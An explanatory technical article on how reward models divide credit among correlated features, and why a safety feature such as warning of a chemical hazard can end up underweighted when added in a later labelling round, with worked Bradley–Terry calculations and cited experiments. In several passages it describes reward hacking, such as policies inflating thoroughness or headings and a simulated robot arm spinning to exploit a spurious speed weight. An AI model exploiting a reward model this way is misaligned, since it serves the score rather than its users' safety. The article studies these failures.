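# How reward models divide credit among correlated features, and whether safety features added later are neglected

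## What a reward model learns from, and the two questions about credit

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use that score to train another model, most often a chatbot, or to select among its outputs. A good answer is very hard to define in a formula, but most people can pick the better of two answers. A reward model lets developers turn many such choices into a score that a computer can apply millions of times without asking anyone.

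Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the choices while training a second network, called the policy, to maximise it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to text. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the resulting reward model was used to train GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the technique as now only one part of training a chatbot, alongside imitating good answers and practising on tasks whose results a program can check. It is still the part that deals with preferences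 that are hard to quantify.

### From pairs to weights

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with a mark on the answer the labeller preferred. Suppose a user asks how to get rust off a bicycle chain. One answer lists what to buy, the order of the steps and how long to soak the chain. The other is an instruction to scrub it with a wire brush. The labeller marks the longer answer, and the data include that choice but not the reason for it.

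To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The margin, m, is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, and σ(m) is the probability the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The loss on a pair is −log σ(m). At a margin of 0 the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2 the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the reward model scores the rejected answer higher by 2, the margin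 is −2 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls "logistic regression on reward differences". A score of 5 means nothing by itself, because adding 5 to every answer's score leaves every margin unchanged.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer the other 20%. A reward model that could use only that phrase would minimize its loss at the weight w where σ(w) = 0.8, which is w = log 4, or about 1.39. Ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would give the same weight. The weight depends on how often the phrase and the choice occur together, not on what caused the choice, which is why Wang and colleagues class such errors as ones that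 more data of the same kind cannot fix.

### Features, and the credit each one gets

A feature is any property of an answer that someone can measure or detect, such as its length or whether it warns of a danger. The simplest reward model with two features is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

For a preference pair, d₁ and d₂ are the preferred answer's values on the two features minus the other answer's values. The margin is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, and each feature's credit is the term it contributes to this sum.

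Each training step changes the weight of feature i by an amount proportional to

$$(1-\sigma(m))\, d_i$$

Because of the factor dᵢ, a feature's weight does not change on a pair in which both answers have the feature equally. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the error that remains on the pair. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero and 0.04 when the margin is 3.2. Both weights' updates share this factor, so when one feature adds to the margin, the update to the other feature's weight shrinks.

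Real reward models are large neural networks, but their last step is usually a weighted sum too. As Lambert explains, the usual design takes a language model and attaches a small linear layer, which turns the network's final internal state into the score. Unlike f₁ and f₂, which are fixed, the features in this sum are thousands of learned quantities that change during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also treats the ideal score as weights times features, and uses this to explain a familiar fault. If most of the better answers in a dataset are highly detailed, the weight on detail may rise for all requests, even those where detail is irrelevant.

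Features are correlated when they tend to differ in the same direction across the preference pairs. A spurious feature predicts the preference in the training data without being a reason for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it carries no further information about the true quality of the answer once the prompt and all the other features are known. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) splits the margin into a core part and a spurious part, and describes two ways the spurious part grows. A spurious difference may predict the winner directly, or it may do so through its correlation with a core difference.

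### An example with a late feature

Most of this literature is about features that should have no weight, such as length or flattery. The harder case is when two correlated features should both have some weight.

Let feature 1 be 1 for a thorough answer and 0 for a cursory one. Let feature 2 be 1 if the answer identifies a danger in the request and 0 if it does not. In a first round of labelling, the requests are harmless, like the one about the bicycle chain, so no answer identifies a danger. Labellers prefer the thorough answer in each pair. Every pair has d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, so w₁ grows and w₂ stays at its starting value.

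Then the developers begin to care about danger and commission a second round. In a typical request, someone wants to clean mouldy tiles with bleach and vinegar, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. The developers tell labellers to prefer answers that point this out. These answers also happen to be the thorough ones, perhaps because the model that wrote them tends to do everything well or nothing well. Every pair in this round has d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1, so either feature alone would predict every choice. Identifying a danger is a late feature, one that begins to vary in the training data only after the reward model has been trained on other features.

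The example is invented, but its set-up has precedents. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them, a process that can be repeated indefinitely. Their labellers prioritised helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A team that carried the evaluation priorities into its next round of labelling would be in a situation much like the one in the example.

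The first question is how much credit each feature gets when several are present from the start and predict the preference equally well. The second is whether a feature added in the second round ends up with less credit than it would have had if it had been there from the start.

The two questions are easy to confuse. A small w₂ might be the effect of feature 2 arriving late, or it might be the share that feature 2 would have received anyway, since thoroughness predicts the choice in both rounds and danger in only one. Separating these explanations requires changing only the order of the pairs. One reward model trains on all the pairs shuffled together, another trains on the first round and then the second, and any difference in w₂ is the effect of lateness. Psychologists who study animal learning use the term "blocking" for weak learning about a new cue when an old one already predicts the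 outcome. Whether blocking happens in a reward model may depend on seemingly minor training choices, such as whether the second round starts from the old weights and whether it includes the old pairs.

### A different problem with the same name

In reinforcement learning, "credit assignment" usually means dividing credit over time, not among features. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates this with chess, where the program gets +1 for a win at the end of the game, though the final move is certainly not the only one that contributed to the win. This problem has become acute for language models that work through long tasks. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on it and cites one software-engineering set-up in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments), with a reward only at the end. One wrong step early on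 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

Neuroscientists distinguish temporal credit assignment, which identifies which past event led to an outcome, from structural credit assignment, which identifies which of many simultaneous inputs was responsible (González-Redondo, Garrido and colleagues, 2025, *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model*). How a reward model divides credit among correlated features and whether it neglects features added later are both structural questions. They concern properties that are present together in one answer, and they arise before any policy has taken a step. They also remain when a long task is scored step by step, because a process reward model, which scores each step separately, still has to split each step's score among that step's features.

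### Why a wrong split matters

A wrong split of credit may do no harm on the training pairs. For example, three reward models whose weights each add up to 3.2 but are split differently all give the labeller's choice in a second-round pair a probability of 0.96.

Suppose the policy produces two new answers to the request about bleach and vinegar. The first is thorough. It covers which cloth to use, how long to leave each liquid on the tiles and how to keep the mould from coming back, but it never mentions the gas. The second is two sentences long and says not to let the liquids mix. These answers form a conflict pair, in which the old feature favours the first answer and the new feature favours the second, and neither round of labelling contained such a pair.

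| Weight on thoroughness | Weight on identifying the danger | Score of the thorough answer | Score of the short warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

All three reward models would rank every held-out pair from either round correctly. The first round still counts against the model in the bottom row, because a weight of 0.2 on thoroughness gives the labeller's choice in a first-round pair a probability of only 0.55, compared with 0.95 for a weight of 3.0. Nothing in either round counts against the model in the top row, which rewards the dangerous answer.

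Optimisation then amplifies the difference. Developers normally train the policy to raise its score while penalising it for drifting from its starting model. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result that an answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the weights in the top row multiply the odds of the thorough answer against the short warning by e^2.8, or about 16. Halving β raises the factor to about 270, while equal weights would leave the odds unchanged.

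Training may also push the policy toward answers that are thorough but miss a danger. The policy can add steps and headings to any answer, while spotting a danger takes knowledge that it may lack, so thoroughness is probably the easier way to a high score. It takes experiments to find out how far real training moves a policy away from the answers used to check the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a published reward model, with a penalty for length subtracted from the reward. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open trivia questions. Neither confidence nor accuracy had changed in runs without the penalty. The experiment did not involve a safety feature added later, but it does show that correcting for one feature can change another that nobody had targeted.

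### What kinds of evidence there are

A derivation, like the one that gives log 4 above, shows what must happen if its assumptions hold, and these can be hard to meet. Lamparth and colleagues assume that no feature exactly duplicates another on the data used for checking. The second round of the bleach example, taken alone, breaks that assumption. Moya and colleagues prove their main results for a policy with fixed features and small changes to the training data, then test separately whether the predictions hold for neural networks.

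Experiments on small networks can test a mechanism in cases the derivations don't cover, because the researcher controls when each feature appears and can repeat the run with the features in a different order. But the features are often colours or shapes, and results about those may not carry over to a language model that already has some representation of danger before it sees any preference pairs. Experiments like that of Wang and colleagues, which used a planted phrase and a real language model, are closer to that case.

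Audits measure what finished language reward models respond to, and they are the only evidence about the models developers actually use. An audit can show that a reward model gives little weight to a warning, but it can seldom show why. The low weight might come from the order of training, from the division of credit among correlated features, or from labellers who did not care about warnings.

Nobody seems to have published the test that would settle the question. It would involve training one language reward model on thoroughness first and the redundant danger feature second, training another on the same pairs in shuffled order, and comparing the two models on pairs where the two features conflict.

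## How credit is divided among features that are trained together

Suppose that thoroughness and identifying a danger both vary from the first day of labelling, and that the preferred answer is always ahead on both by the same amount. Then d₁ = d₂ on every pair, and the margin is

$$m = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\, d_1$$

The loss depends only on the margin, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. If the best sum is 2, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit equally well. Weights of (5, −3) fit just as well, but would lower an answer's score for identifying a danger. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable. Adding more pairs of this kind doesn't determine the split, since each one only gives information about the sum.

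### What a few disagreements decide

Correlated features in real data usually favour different answers in some pairs. For example, each of 1,000 pairs might contain one accurate and one inaccurate answer, one of them long and the other short. The accurate answer is the long one in 975 pairs and the short one in the other 25, so the correlation between accuracy and length is 0.95. If labellers choose the accurate answer 80% of the time regardless of length, the correct weights are log 4, or 1.39, for accuracy and 0 for length.

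The 975 pairs in which accuracy and length agree give an estimate of w₁ + w₂ with a standard error of about 0.08. The estimate of w₁ − w₂ comes from only 25 pairs, and its standard error is about 0.5. The weight on length is half the difference between these two estimates, so its standard error is about 0.25. If the features were uncorrelated, 1,000 pairs would give a standard error of 0.08. A correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 10 when ρ is 0.95. Developers would then need about ten times as many pairs to estimate the weights as precisely as they could with uncorrelated features.

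Those 25 pairs also make the weights sensitive to small lapses in labelling. Suppose that when accuracy and length disagree, labellers choose the accurate answer only 65% of the time. That changes about four labels in 1,000. The best fit now satisfies

$$w_1 + w_2 = \log\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \log\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62$$

which gives 1.00 for accuracy and 0.38 for length. Length has gained more than a quarter of the total weight. Yet the old weights and the new ones pick the same winner in every one of the 1,000 pairs, so held-out accuracy would not reveal the change.

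### Accurate reward models that fail in use

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how harmful a learned reward can be even when its accuracy is high. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), and scratching a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). Each task had a known true reward, which they used to generate 52,326 preference pairs. They trained a small neural network on the pairs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

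| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on test pairs | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the failed behaviour a higher score than the successful behaviour (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so bad luck in training the policy does not explain these failures.

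The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. Speed varied only modestly among the training runs, but the policy could spin the arm much faster than in any of them, fast enough for the speed term to outweigh everything else in the predicted reward.

The feeding task failed in a different way. Nearly all the training runs brought the spoon toward the mouth from in front, so the absolute distance to the mouth and the signed distance (positive in front, negative behind) decreased together. The reward model credited the signed distance, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

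Tien and colleagues call inputs with no bearing on the true reward "distractor features". In Reacher, these were the joint angles and velocities. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and the policy did worse the more of them the researchers left in. Removing them also slightly raised accuracy on held-out pairs, so the data contained some evidence against the distractors, and non-identifiability doesn't fully explain the problem. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the problem came from a position that does affect the true reward.

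Hiding a feature that the true reward depends on did even more harm. When the reward model could not observe the food on the spoon, success on the Feeding task fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden still succeeded 99.0% of the time. The learned reward model put extra weight on the distance to the mouth and on irrelevant joint movements, and the robot delivered an empty spoon.

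Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality throughout. When preferences were noisy, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Chatbots differ greatly from robot arms, but a chatbot can inflate a feature with a small weight in the same way, for instance by adding headings.

The same kind of mistake can occur without a learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. Agents trained by reinforcement learning could confuse getting the coin with running to the right.

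### Two routes to a spurious weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that even unlimited data generally doesn't remove all spurious weights. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the linear case they analyse, the DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, so the result also applies to reward models.

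Let feature c be the real reason for the preference and feature s a spurious one. Write μ_c and μ_s for the average amounts by which the preferred answer is ahead on each, and measure both features in units that make their average squared difference 1. Let ρ be the average product of the two differences, which plays the role of the correlation. When margins are small, the error 1 − σ(m) is close to 1/2 − m/4. Training stops moving the weights when

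$$w_c + \rho\, w_s = 2\mu_c, \qquad \rho\, w_c + w_s = 2\mu_s$$

and solving for the spurious weight gives

$$w_s = \frac{2(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}$$

The two terms in the numerator correspond to what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias and correlation leakage. Mean bias occurs when the spurious difference predicts the winner, and it raises the spurious weight from the first update. Leakage comes through the spurious feature's correlation with the real reason for the preference, so it can occur even if preferred answers are, on average, no longer than rejected ones. Under the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero if either μ_s or ρ is non-zero.

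The qualifier "generically" is needed because the terms have opposite signs and cancel when μ_s = ρμ_c. This happens in the 1,000 pairs above if labellers ignore length. Accurate answers win 80% of the time, so μ_c is 0.6. Long answers win 78.5% of the time, so μ_s is 0.57, which is 0.95 × 0.6, and the weight on length is zero. This also holds when margins are not small. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on the real reasons alone, and the reward model can represent those reasons, then unlimited data with some disagreement between the features will drive every spurious weight to zero.

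So the theorem doesn't show that every feature correlated with quality keeps some weight forever. A spurious feature keeps its weight if it helps to predict the label in a way that the fitted real reasons do not. That can happen because it sways labellers, because the reward model can't observe a real reason (like the food on the spoon), or because a weighted sum is too crude to capture how the reasons combine. The same researchers make a stronger claim in a reply to a reader of their post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. They write that, given their assumptions, ordinary training will put weight on looking good even if the labels perfectly match actual goodness. This is too strong as a general claim, since the cancellation above is a counterexample.

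But these exceptions are probably common in practice. Moya and colleagues also passed causal and spurious features through a random nonlinear function and trained a small neural network on the result. On pairs that reversed the spurious correlation, the network chose the better answer only about 25% of the time, well below chance. Increasing the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 did not change that figure.

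### How the training method fills the gap

When the data don't determine how credit is split between features, the training method does. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 3 on feature 1 and by 1 on feature 2. The updates to the two weights differ only in the factor dᵢ, the difference on feature i, so w₁ moves three times as far as w₂ at every step. If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂.

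Each feature's credit is its weight times the size of its difference, and the weight is already proportional to that size. Feature 1 is three times as large as feature 2, so it gets 3 × 3 = 9 times the credit, or nine tenths of the total. In general, gradient descent from zero weights divides credit among perfectly correlated features in proportion to their squared sizes.

The size of a hand-coded feature depends partly on its units. Measuring length in hundreds of words instead of words divides its squared size by 10,000. In a language model, the relevant size is how far the network's internal state moves when an answer gains the feature. Turning an answer from prose into bullet points may well move that state further than adding one sentence about chlorine gas, though this is a guess.

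The squared-size rule assumes plain gradient descent. Tien and colleagues used Adam, as do most people who train neural networks. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. For two perfectly correlated features, this cancels the factor of 3 in the updates, so both weights grow at the same rate and feature 1 ends up with three quarters of the credit instead of nine tenths.

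Developers often also penalize large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. The table compares four ways the same two features can produce a margin of 2.

| w₁ | w₂ | Feature 2's share of the credit | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of absolute values (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 | 0% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
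| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 100% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The L2 penalty is lowest at the nine-to-one split that gradient descent reaches anyway, while the L1 penalty is lowest when feature 1 gets all the credit. If the features were the same size, the L2 penalty would be lowest at an even split. The L1 penalty would be the same for every split without negative weights, so small accidents in the data would determine the split. An L2 penalty therefore tends to spread credit across correlated features, while an L1 penalty tends to give it to only some of them. A developer who wants a short, readable list of reasons may prefer the L1 penalty, but it is risky if one of two redundant features is a safety feature.

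Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find a related pattern in regression with many features. They measure a spurious feature's simplicity by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, which is its variance along the direction where it varies most and is closely related to its squared size. They also prove a trade-off between spurious correlation and test loss. Using the spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data, so developers who watch only that loss have no reason to object.

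### Gradient starvation

A strong feature can also leave a weak one with far less credit than the weak one would get alone. Suppose gradient descent trains the feature of size 1 alone until its margin is 2.9. After the same amount of training alongside the feature of size 3, its credit is only 0.53.

At the start, the margin m is zero, the error 1 − σ(m) is 0.5, and both weights grow. The large feature supplies most of the margin, which soon reaches 3. The error is then about 0.05, so each update is about a tenth of its original size. By this point the small feature has a credit of only 0.3. It still predicts every label correctly, but little error is left for it to reduce.

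Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give this process a formal definition. They consider a very wide neural network, whose output is nearly linear in its parameters, and separate what it can learn from the data into independent directions, which they call features. Each has a strength s, and z* is the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

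Making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2, even though feature 2 itself is unchanged. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two features when feature 1 is stronger and the two are slightly coupled, meaning they share training examples. If each feature had its own examples, fitting one would not affect the other's errors.

The proof is for a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. This loss has the same logistic form as the reward model's loss on a preference pair, so the argument should also apply to a linear reward model. It would not apply with squared error, where a network of this kind learns the independent directions separately.

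Their simplest demonstration has two classes of points in a plane. In the first version, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. They then shift the points slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes with a gap of 0.1. The network now uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points even though its training loss is nearly zero. Longer training, weight decay, Adam and a different architecture all fail to restore the curved boundary.

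The remedy they propose, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the network's weights with a penalty on its squared outputs. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to minimise

$$-\log \sigma(m) + \frac{\lambda}{2} m^2$$

With λ = 0.1, the total loss per pair is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. Beyond that, the penalty grows faster than the rest of the loss falls. A strong feature usually gives some pairs too much margin and others too little. Because excess margin now raises the loss, the network can lower it by using other features to even out the margins. In the two-class example, spectral decoupling brought back the curved boundary.

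Pezeshki and colleagues also tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, but in only 10% of the test images. A network scored 23.7% on the test images with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% that a network scored on greyscale images.

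The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both this network and the ordinary one based their predictions on colour and got 9.4% right. But the ordinary network's predictions had near-total confidence and the other's did not, so shape could override colour in the network trained with spectral decoupling when both were present. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at test results, which developers can't do when they don't know what will change after training. They therefore describe the result as a probe of how far the method can control what a network learns.

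The task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, and with ordinary training, accuracy was 40.4% on the group where the model did worst. A variant of spectral decoupling raised that figure to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

At least in a linear model, spectral decoupling can't help when two features are perfectly correlated, as in the example that began this section. Its penalty depends only on the margin, so the updates to both weights still share a common factor and the nine-to-one split remains. To change the split, spectral decoupling needs examples in which the strong feature is less predictive than the weak one.

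Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that it protects networks from overfitting when the strong features still work after training. It is also the right outcome when the weak feature is spurious.

### Easy features and hard ones

In a deep network, a feature's strength also depends on how easily the network can extract it from the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with images of shapes, each with a texture and a colour. In one experiment, shape and colour were perfectly redundant in the training images. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so either feature was enough to classify every image. In another experiment, shape and texture were redundant. After training a network to classify the images, Hermann and Lampinen froze it and trained a linear decoder to read each feature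 from its internal layers.

Among redundant features, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture, in both network designs tested. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode after training than in a network with random weights. Training removed some of the information about shape even though shape predicted every label perfectly.

The untrained networks had already shown the same order, with colour easiest to decode, then shape, then texture, so which feature will dominate is partly predictable before training starts. When one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second was partly correlated with it, training usually suppressed the second feature or left it unchanged. Training slightly enhanced the second feature only when the two matched in 90% of images.

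Decoding shows what information a network contains, not what its output relies on. Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance directly in a further experiment. They gave a small network strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which required combining digits that had no predictive value individually. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on data in which the other was uninformative. The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

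*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this kind of reversal early in training. A network learns a spurious feature faster than the real one if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.8 the spurious feature has to be about 1.7 times as strong as the real one, and at α = 0.95 only 1.1 times. The left-hand side resembles μ_s, the average difference that sets the size of the first update in the linear model. The condition concerns only early training, but starvation can turn an early lead into a lasting one.

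Tien and colleagues found that one feature in the Itch Scratching task was hard for the reward model to learn. Whether the robot had scratched depended on a combination of contact, movement and force. The model had all the necessary inputs but failed to learn the combination, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. When the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched, the policy's performance rose sharply.

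Identifying a danger is probably a hard feature in this sense, whereas length and layout are visible on the surface of the text. For example, bleach and vinegar are each normal to mention in cleaning advice, and only the combination calls for a warning.

### Features that a language model already has

A language model is trained on a lot of text about bleach before it is trained on any preference pairs, so the order that Hermann and Lampinen found in untrained image networks is weak evidence of which features are easy for a language model.

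Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, to choose the better of two invented hotels. The better hotel depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Other features, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated with it at 0.99 in the training data. The prompt stated both kinds of feature in plain words. The model chose correctly in 92% of pairs like those in training, 74% of pairs without the correlation and 64% of pairs with the correlation reversed.

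The drop shows that irrelevant details had gained substantial credit. But a model that relied only on them would have been wrong nearly every time once the correlation was reversed, so the real reasons must have kept a large share. Perhaps pretraining helped, since almost everything written about choosing hotels treats price as a reason and lobby size as irrelevant. Comparing the 64% with the 25% from the small network without pretraining can't show whether it did, because the tasks and data also differed.

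In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model on real pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, with the safe answer always labelled as preferred. They added emojis to both answers, usually more to the safe one, so that emoji count predicted the preference almost as well as safety did. They then reversed the pattern, giving the safe answer fewer emojis. The model favoured the safe answer in only 59.3% of the reversed pairs, even after the researchers had added 500 randomly chosen ties to the training data to weaken the effect of emojis. Emojis still received much of the credit, although safety was present from the first training step and predicted every label.

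## Why a feature added later may gain little weight

In an experiment published in 1969, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats to fear a noise by following it with a shock. He then presented the noise together with a light, followed by the same shock, and finally tested the light alone. The rats showed little fear of it. A control group that had skipped the first stage feared the light strongly, although both groups had experienced the light with the shock equally often. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) explains that earlier theories held that an animal associates a cue with an outcome because they occur together, so the two groups should have behaved the same. Kamin proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. On his account, the rats already expected the shock when they heard the noise, so they didn't learn to associate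 it with the light.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, which describes a program for simulating theories of animal learning, give it in essentially this form:

$$\Delta V_x = \alpha_x\, \beta \left(\lambda - \sum_i V_i\right)$$

V_x is how strongly cue x predicts the outcome, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and α_x and β reflect how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The sum runs over all the cues present. Earlier equations subtracted only V_x from λ, so each cue's strength changed as if no other cue were present. The Rescorla–Wagner rule subtracts the sum, so all the cues share one error, just as all the features of a reward model share the factor 1 − σ(m).

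### With squared error, the loss is permanent

The Rescorla–Wagner rule is also the gradient descent update for a linear model with squared error, a loss that developers often use for reward models that predict numerical ratings. Suppose the target is a margin of exactly 1 and only thoroughness varies in the first round. Each training step changes the weight on thoroughness, w₁, by a(1 − w₁), where a is the learning rate, so the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − a. After p₁ steps the error is (1 − a)^p₁.

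In the second round, the preferred answer is also ahead by 1 on identifying a danger. Every step now adds the same amount to both weights until the error is gone, so each weight gains half of whatever error the first round left:

$$w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^{p_1}$$

Without the first round, w₂ would have ended at 0.5. With a = 0.1 and p₁ = 20, the first round leaves 12% of the error, and w₂ ends at 0.06. More joint training doesn't raise w₂, because neither weight moves once the error is zero. If joint training stops early, w₂ is still 12% of what it would have been without the first round, because the error shrinks by the same factor per step in both cases.

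This comparison copies Kamin's control group, which was never trained on the noise alone. A developer would more naturally compare the late feature's weight with the weight it would get if the same pairs were shuffled. The first-round pairs require w₁ = 1, and the second-round pairs require w₁ + w₂ = 1. Training on both until the error disappears therefore gives w₂ = 0, which is less than the 0.06 the feature gets when it is added later. The new feature is weak here because thoroughness alone fits every pair in the data, so changing the order would not help.

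### With unanimous choices, the new weight grows very slowly

At least when labellers always agree, a larger margin always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss a little. The old feature therefore can't bring the loss exactly to its minimum, so there is always some gradient left to change the new feature's weight.

Suppose the first round ends with a weight of 4 on thoroughness and 0 on identifying a danger, and both features differ by 1 in every second-round pair. Let u be the new weight, and treat training as continuous, with time measured so that each weight moves at a rate equal to the error. Both weights move at the same rate, so the old weight is always 4 + u and the margin is 4 + 2u. The new weight then obeys

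$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{4+2u}}$$

which integrates to

$$t = u + \frac{e^4}{2}\left(e^{2u}-1\right)$$

The new weight reaches 1 after about 175 time units. If both weights had started at zero, the factor e⁴ would be 1 and the new weight would reach 1 in 4.2 units, so the first round makes its growth about 42 times slower. This is the same mechanism as gradient starvation, except that the old feature is ahead because it started earlier.

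The first round takes about 58 units of training to raise the weight on thoroughness from 0 to 4. The table shows what happens if each kind of pair gets 58 units.

| Training | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on identifying the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Second-round pairs only, from zero | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Both rounds shuffled together | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| First round, then second round | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The new feature loses 1.0 because the data include the first-round pairs, and another 0.8 because it is added late. If we compared this result only with the top row, which corresponds to Kamin's control group, we would wrongly attribute the whole loss to lateness.

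If training on second-round pairs continues, both weights keep growing by equal amounts, so the gap between them stays at 4. Their ratio tends to 1, but the new weight takes about 81,000 time units to reach half the old one and about 5 × 10³² to reach nine tenths. In a conflict pair, the thorough answer that never mentions the gas scores 4 higher than the short warning, so the reward model gives it a 98% chance of being preferred however long the second round lasts.

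### With disagreement among labellers, the new weight can even be negative

Real labellers disagree, and this changes the result. If they choose the thorough answer in 80% of the first-round pairs, training stops at a weight of log 4, or 1.39, as with the planted phrase.

The new weight depends on how often labellers agree in the second round. If they again choose the better answer 80% of the time, the margin is already right, so the average update is zero and the new weight stays at zero. If identifying a danger makes the choice clearer and agreement rises to 95%, the best margin becomes log 19, or 2.94. Each weight increases by half of the missing 1.56, so the new one ends at 0.78. The table compares this result with other ways of training, each continued until the average update is zero.

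| Agreement in the second round | New weight, second round only | New weight, both rounds shuffled | New weight, first round then second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 1.56 | 0.78 |

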